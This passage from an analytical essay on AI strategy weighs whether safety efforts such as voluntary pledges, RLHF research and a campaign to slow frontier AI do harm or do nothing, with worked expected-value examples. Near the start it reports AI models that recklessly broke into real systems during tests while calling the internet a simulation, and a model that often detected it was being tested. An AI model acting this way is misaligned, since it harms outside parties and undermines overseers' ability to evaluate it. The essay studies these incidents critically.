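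The tests that Anthropic ran look harmful under a tougher comparison, against properly sealed tests. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Sealed tests could have measured the same hacking skills without harming anyone.

A sealed test might have missed the models' recklessness, though. Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mainly to faulty test environments, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, concluding that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly in pursuit of their task. Its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. On this point the audits achieved nothing, and they did harm if anyone took fewer precautions because of them.

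Anthropic has since built simulations of the incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most worrying case, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The lower rate is encouraging, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for behavior on the real internet.

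### Commitments that may change nothing

A company's promise to limit its own work might have no effect. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and nobody can enforce the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Neither fact proves that the commitment had no effect, because employees, customers and journalists can hold a company to a promise that no court would enforce. Even a firm pledge has no effect if the company would have done the same without it, or if the situation it covers never arises.

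Anthropic paused some of its work in July and August, after it had dropped the pledge, so it evidently didn't need the pledge to make pauses of that kind. This is a small piece of evidence, because the pauses were partial and short, and they followed incidents that the company had to explain in public. A pledge would matter most when stopping is expensive and a competitor is about to overtake. We have no comparable cases from before and after the policy change in which those conditions held.

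To tell whether a company's commitment had no effect or gave false reassurance, researchers would need evidence about both the company and the people who rely on the commitment. Internal records might show whether the company delayed a release because of its commitment or had already planned the delay for other reasons. Legislators who rely on the commitment might weaken a bill, and customers might skip their own checks. If this happened enough, the commitment would be harmful even if the company became a little more careful.

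The second kind of evidence is hard to interpret, because a legislator who never wanted a law can cite a voluntary commitment as the reason for opposing it. The evidence would be more convincing if legislators who had supported a bill stopped supporting it after the commitment was made, while similar bills on subjects without a commitment kept their support.

An unconvincing safety claim does not prove false reassurance either. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material from the company, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may still be correct, and readers may not have relied on it. The review also shows that outside experts can check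 such claims when a company gives them access, which makes a false claim less likely to reassure people for long.

Specific commitments are easier to evaluate. Since the July incidents, Anthropic has asked outside organisations to do three things when they test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards: check that the environment is sealed, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. An inspector can see whether a tester does these things.

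It is harder to tell whether the new practices prevent intrusions, because intrusions are so rare. At the earlier rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, we would expect about two in the next 100,000. Even if the practices achieved nothing, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing none, so a clean record would be encouraging but not conclusive.

### Human feedback and the race it may have helped to start

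In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about AI risk helped develop the method, which OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. People disagree about whether this early research left the world safer. An experiment can show how RLHF changes a model's behaviour, but no experiment can rerun history without that research.

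Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He was not persuaded by arguments that it had done harm overall, but he accepted that such research is not automatically beneficial and has to address real alignment problems.

Part of the disagreement is over whether RLHF made AI much more profitable. If it did, it may have drawn in investment that brought dangerous systems closer. One argument in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is that RLHF mattered little to profits, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. A critic who attributed ChatGPT's recent success mostly to RLHF found this argument baffling. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra research spending would have, by setting off a race between Google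 and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value.

Even if that guess is right, it describes the effect of ChatGPT, not the effect of the safety researchers who worked on RLHF. Suppose 80% of ChatGPT's effect depended on RLHF, and there was a 25% chance that nobody else would have developed the method in time. The early research would then account for an expected $2 billion. To judge whether the research did more harm than good, one would still have to convert that money into risk and subtract the research's safety benefits, and there is no agreed way to do either.

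Another participant in the same discussion doubted that the method depended on safety researchers at all. The commenter credited John Schulman's team with building ChatGPT and said that the team, which already specialized in reinforcement learning, would probably have used RLHF or something equally good. This is a strong reply to the charge of harm, but it weakens the case for benefit just as much, because if other people would have done the same work at the same time, the early research neither sped up AI nor made it safer. Anyone who believes the research did good has to identify something the safety researchers did sooner or better than their replacements would have.

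The same problem arises on a larger scale with the AI companies. People worried about AI risk helped to found or shape OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which later built some of the most capable systems in the world. Critics regard this as one of the worst results of concern about AI safety, because each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Defenders reply that the same talented people might otherwise have worked at companies that gave safety less weight.

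The reply depends on an assumption about where those people would otherwise have gone. If they would have built equally powerful systems for less careful employers, founding the new companies probably made AI safer without making it arrive much sooner. If many of them would have stayed in universities or studied safety full time, the new companies sped up the industry. Each is probably true of some of them. Investment also complicates the comparison, because the money that went into these companies might otherwise have gone to their rivals or left the field.

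The events of 2026 gave some evidence for each side. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their own failures, delayed some of their work and agreed to outside investigations, which less careful companies might not have done. But their models were also the ones that broke into other people's systems, and nobody knows whether anyone else would have built such capable models by then. Anthropic now argues that the whole industry needs a verifiable way to control its pace, in part to prevent a race to the bottom. This suggests that a company's own caution isn't enough to remove the pressure its presence adds.

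If these companies brought powerful AI forward by a year, the harm depends on how much safer, if at all, people would have made it with an extra year to prepare.

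## Which error should AI strategy guard against first?

A founder who starts an AI company to improve safety can hire well, spend wisely and still leave the world less safe if the added competition does more harm than the founder's care prevents. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls a point like this a crucial consideration, meaning one that would overturn a plan, rather than just adjust its details, if its backers took it into account. He gives the example of a hiker who is working out an exact bearing and how much water to carry, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the calculations are worthless.

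Some crucial considerations reduce a plan's value to zero, and others make it negative. A campaign to delay a company's next model achieves nothing if the company was going to delay it anyway, and does harm if the delay lets a reckless competitor take the lead. In the first case the campaign wastes its budget however well it is run, while in the second, running it better increases the damage.

Bostrom noticed that crucial considerations often come in sequences, each reversing the advice of the one before, which he calls deliberation ladders. In the case of voting, the first consideration is that your vote could help put the better candidate in office. But one vote almost never decides an election, so you could spend the time better. Then again, an election affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it is worth a trip to the polling station. But if the result is that close,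 about half the voters have backed the wrong candidate, so either the candidates are about equally good or voters are very poor judges, probably including you. Nearly every objection on this ladder is that the vote achieves nothing, and someone who votes needlessly loses an hour.

His ladder for nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, is more dangerous. It starts with the argument that we should fund nanotechnology for its uses in medicine and clean energy. But it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so we shouldn't. But somebody will develop it eventually, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first. The responsible people are already ahead, though, so more money would only shorten the time left to prepare. But nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, so starting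 early gives more time to prepare.

One later rung is the argument that superintelligent AI should come first because it could remove the dangers of nanotechnology. Another is the worry that opposing the funding will antagonise the scientists whom safety advocates need to influence. Almost every rung changes the sign, so someone who stops one rung too early pushes in the wrong direction. Bostrom remarked that the same template could apply to other technologies, and several of these rungs have reappeared in the debate over slowing AI.

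### The case for guarding against harm

People can usually try something else after a wasted effort, but some harm is permanent. Nobody can withdraw the instructions for a weapon once they are published, and a developer who gives up the lead may never get it back. 80,000 Hours lists ways that well-meaning people do accidental harm, such as damaging the reputation of a young field or crowding out a better project. Neither harm would show up in an evaluation of the project's own results.

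Harm also becomes more likely as more people are free to act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose five groups are each deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication would do good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With twenty groups, that chance rises to 88%. If five groups instead pay for the same useless project, they waste only their five budgets.

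The 41% is too high if the groups rely on the same evidence, because they will then tend to be right or wrong together. It also applies only if they don't consult one another. If the five groups voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to be wrong for the decision to be wrong, which would happen only 0.9% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that each group give weight to the others' judgement before acting alone.

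However, the curse isn't an argument for caution in general. If a helpful plan needs all five groups to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that somebody blocks it is 41%. An agreement among AI companies to slow down has this problem, whereas any one company can build a dangerous system alone. The curse therefore makes both building too fast and rash attempts to prevent it more likely.

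### The case for guarding against waste

Null results are much more common than harms wherever researchers have counted both. In the crime-prevention data, harms would need to be about 17 times as large as the average benefit to account for more of the total loss than null results do. AI safety also has few experienced people, and a year on a useless project keeps one of them from useful work.

Time may also be short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, a three-month review of a plan to prevent this would take a quarter to half of the available time.

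Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" that donors, like investors in start-ups, can accept a project that is more than 90% likely to fail if success would be valuable enough. Suppose ten projects cost one unit each, and each has a 10% chance of a benefit worth 50 units and otherwise does nothing. A donor who wanted every grant to succeed would reject all ten, even though together they are worth 40 units on average after costs. The chance that all ten fail is 35%.

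The comparison with investors fails when projects can do harm, because an investor can lose only the stake, while a project can do damage far greater than its budget. If each of the ten projects also had an 8% chance of doing 50 units of harm, their expected value would fall to zero, even though 82% of such projects would still have no effect. Hits-based giving is therefore a good policy for projects that usually fail harmlessly, and the donor needs some reason to think that they do.

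Another argument against excessive caution is that inaction isn't neutral. Doing nothing scores zero in the formula for expected value, but zero only means no change from the default path. Suppose that path carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. A reviewer who blocks a plan that would have cut the chance to 7% leaves the risk three percentage points higher than it could have been. Approving a plan that raises the chance to 13% does as much damage, unless we give extra weight to harms that people cause.

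This is a good reply to anyone who treats inaction as automatically safe. But a dangerous default path does not make any particular plan more likely to work. A desperate situation raises both the value of a plan that helps and the harm from one that makes things worse.

### A campaign to slow frontier AI

Amodei's essay proposes that companies improve their most capable models more slowly, without halting training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

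Suppose a campaign for such a slowdown has a 30% chance of helping, a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of handing the lead to less careful developers. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Amodei. If the benefit is B, the harm is H and the cost is c, then:

expected value = 0.3B − 0.1H − c

If we ignore its cost, the campaign is worth trying only if the harm is less than three times the benefit. If the campaign costs a twentieth of the benefit, that limit drops to 2.5 times.

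Whether a slowdown helps depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been close to useless, because models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

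The campaign might do nothing because companies ignore it. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week it holds back, so no company wants to go first. Even if companies do slow down, it can achieve little. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests on its Astra model. The pause may have improved security. But by Rodriguez's account, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, the testers could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

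Even a successful slowdown might be too short. Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If so, a slowdown of a year or two in one country would leave most of the danger in place.

The main argument that a pause would do harm is that caution puts a company at a disadvantage that only companies with a lead can absorb. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Nicholas Decker (2026) predicts that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible result is that the leader pauses while the laggard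 sprints to overtake. According to the article, making the laggard more worried about catastrophe resolves this situation in the model, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't. The model shows that such a race is possible, but not how likely it is.

Cheating would make this outcome more likely. The New Indian Express points out that the arms treaties Amodei takes as precedents limited things others could see, such as missiles. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering routine questions.

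Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applies the objection to a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In Hirschman's terms, this combines futility with perversity. The two are compatible because a pause could be both unlikely to happen and harmful if it did. Amodei doesn't think the objection rules out a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes his answer as saying that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

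### How careless are the others?

The size of H depends on how much more dangerous AI becomes if someone else takes the lead. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if today's leaders continue as they are, and a successful slowdown would cut it to 7%, a benefit of three percentage points. If the campaign has a 30% chance of success and a 10% chance of handing the lead to someone else, it is worth trying, before counting its costs, as long as the chance of catastrophe under the new leaders would be below 19%. The campaign is clearly worthwhile if that chance would be 12%, but at 25% the harm is five times the benefit and the campaign should not go ahead.

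Developers are poorly placed to estimate this difference. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, complains that plans to stay ahead for the sake of safety rest on the belief that "we are the good guys", just as openly nationalist plans do. At a similar rung of Bostrom's voting ladder, the voter claims to be a better judge than most people, then remembers that almost everyone believes this. If five companies each think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. A company that overestimates how careful it is also overestimates the harm of losing its lead.

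That doesn't make all developers equally careful. Even if they were, losing a lead could do harm, because closer competition leaves everyone less room to delay a risky release. Gaining a lead could do harm too. Anthropic hopes to improve the industry by example, but Mowshowitz argues that its success encourages other companies to race as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

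### When waste decides, and when harm does

We reject a campaign because of waste if it would not be worth its cost even with no risk of harm (pB < c). We reject it because of harm if it would be worth its cost without that risk but isn't once we subtract rH. In the table, we vary the illustrative numbers and give harm, cost and expected value as multiples of the benefit.

| Version of the campaign | Helps | Does nothing | Harms | Size of harm | Cost | Expected value | What decides |
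|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Worth trying |
| Companies mostly ignore it | 4% | 95% | 1% | 1 | 0.05 | −0.02 | Waste |
| The same people could do more elsewhere | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1 | 0.35 | −0.15 | Waste |
| New leaders would be far more reckless | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 0.05 | −0.15 | Harm |
| Only the most careful company slows down | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Harm |

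The two kinds of failure need different fixes. If companies would ignore the campaign, its organisers could seek more influence, for example by backing a law instead of a voluntary pledge. In the fourth row, more influence would make matters worse, and in the fifth it would gain nothing, because the expected benefit and harm would grow by the same amount. In both rows, the organisers would have to change what they were asking for.

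Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes one such change. A leading company would stop its research on new capabilities and move the staff to alignment and products, but it would resume training if other companies didn't follow. If it resumed after only a quarter of the harm in the fourth row had occurred, the harm would fall from 4 to 1, and the campaign would again be worth trying, with the same expected value as the starting case. Irving concedes that this is harder than it sounds, because the company would have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and companies rarely act on such evidence. If it waited too long, it would suffer most of the harm anyway.

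Lifland recommends a similar fallback for countries. He would have America pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

The blogger Scott Alexander raises a different objection. He opposes what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that safety-minded companies should stop whether or not others do, and that their worried employees should quit. Mowshowitz summarizes and rejects his argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and that many actions that make it more likely also reduce the chance of surviving without it. If the most worried people have left the leading companies, they can't make those companies safer.

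An example with invented numbers illustrates this disagreement. Suppose a global pause would give a 90% chance of a good outcome. A campaign for companies to stop unilaterally raises the chance of a pause from 10% to 15%, but cuts the chance of a good outcome without a pause by a tenth. If that chance was originally 60%, it falls to 54%, and the campaign lowers the overall chance of a good outcome from 63% to 59%. If it was originally 20%, the campaign raises the overall chance from 27% to 29%. The campaign is harmful overall if the original chance was above one third. Two people could therefore agree about everything the campaign would do and still disagree about whether it was harmful, because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe in a race.

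Mowshowitz also has a moral objection that doesn't depend on these numbers. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. In effect, this gives extra weight to harms a person helps cause.

### If nobody can tell the sign

These calculations all assume that people can put rough numbers on the chance and size of a harm. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness about long-run effects. In simple cluelessness, we have no reason to expect the effects to be good rather than bad, so we can ignore them. For example, helping a stranger across the road may change who meets whom, and so which people are born centuries later. Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no clear way to weigh them, and the slowdown campaign is a plausible example.

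Anthony DiGiovanni, in essays published since 2025, argues that the problem is worse because nobody has thought of many of the possible consequences. In his view, an honest estimate of an action's total effect is often a range that includes both benefit and harm, and such a range gives an impartial altruist no reason to prefer acting to not acting. Suppose the slowdown has a 30% chance of helping and between a 2% and 30% chance of doing harm, and the harm would be one to five times as large as the benefit. Its expected value before costs then lies between −1.2B and 0.28B.

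One reply is that people have to choose anyway, so they should average over the range. If every value in each range is equally likely, and the chance of harm is independent of its size, the average is −0.18B. Someone who finds the low probabilities of harm more credible, and so uses an average probability of 8% instead of 16%, gets 0.06B. DiGiovanni objects to such averages because we can't tell from the evidence which weights to use. Here, the weights determine whether the average is positive or negative.

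The cluelessness argument isn't a reason to guard against harm first, because the long-run effects of doing nothing are just as hard to estimate as those of acting. If the argument is right, it undermines the case for caution as much as the case for action.

A more practical reply is to judge plans by something closer and easier to assess. Bostrom compares this to chess programs, which can't calculate to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and score the position with simple rules, such as counting each side's pieces. He suggests that altruists maximize the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of its potential, but he stresses that this is only a rule of thumb.

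The rule doesn't remove complex cluelessness, because someone still has to judge whether a slowdown makes catastrophe less likely. A critic can also ask why avoiding catastrophe should be good in the very long run. But the rule makes the question much narrower, and people can investigate parts of it, such as whether rivals follow when a leader slows down. Bostrom notes that in ordinary life, billions of people have tried things and learned from the results, which is why most of us don't keep discovering that our plans have the wrong sign. Efforts that produce results within a few years at least let people do some of that learning.

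### Which efforts need a check before they start?

A check on sign is any attempt to find out, before an effort begins, whether it would do harm, such as a small trial or a review by people who oppose the plan. Suppose the check prevents a share s of the expected harm, but also loses a share f of the expected benefit, because it delays good plans and wrongly blocks some of them. Leaving out costs:

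value with the check = (1 − f)pB − (1 − s)rH

The check is an improvement if srH is greater than fpB, or:

H ÷ B > (f ÷ s) × (p ÷ r)

Suppose a check on the slowdown campaign would prevent half the expected harm and lose a fifth of the expected benefit. If the campaign has a 30% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing harm, the check is worthwhile when the harm would be more than 1.2 times as large as the benefit.

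| Size of harm | Value without the check | Value with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.20B | 0.19B |
| 2B | 0.10B | 0.14B |
| 4B | −0.10B | 0.04B |
| 6B | −0.30B | −0.06B |

The campaign in the third row is worth trying only with the check, and the one in the last row is a bad idea even with it.

The threshold is higher for efforts that seldom backfire. In the crime-prevention data, significant benefits were about ten times as common as significant harms, so the same check would be worthwhile only for harms more than about four times the benefit. The threshold is higher still if people can stop an effort soon after it goes wrong. If they could stop the slowdown after a tenth of the harm, a check beforehand would be worthwhile only if the full harm were more than 12 times the benefit, and it would usually be better to start and watch closely. A slow check is also less useful in an emergency.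 A check that lost half the benefit to prevent half the harm would help only if the campaign was not worth trying without it.

An effort needs a check on whether it helps or harms if it could plausibly backfire, the damage could be at least as large as the benefit, and nobody could reverse the damage in time. Publishing research that could help attackers, founding a company to build more capable AI, and persuading the most careful developer to stop with no plan for restarting all meet these conditions. The case for checking is stronger if many groups could take the same step alone, because each group's estimate of the risk leaves out the chance that another will make the mistake.

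If researchers can try a training method on a copy of a model in a sealed test environment, the method doesn't need a separate review first, because the experiment is itself the check. A study of past technology policies is unlikely to do much damage. For work like this, waste is the more important risk, so it's worth asking beforehand what else the same people could be doing.

Some of the checking for a slowdown could be quick. A company with an eight-month lead that pauses for three months will still be ahead when it resumes, even if no rival pauses too, as long as its rivals don't speed up. It will have less of a lead to use for caution later, which is Decker's worry. A company with a two-month lead would lose it during the same pause, so before pausing it would need evidence that its rivals would follow, or a date on which to resume.
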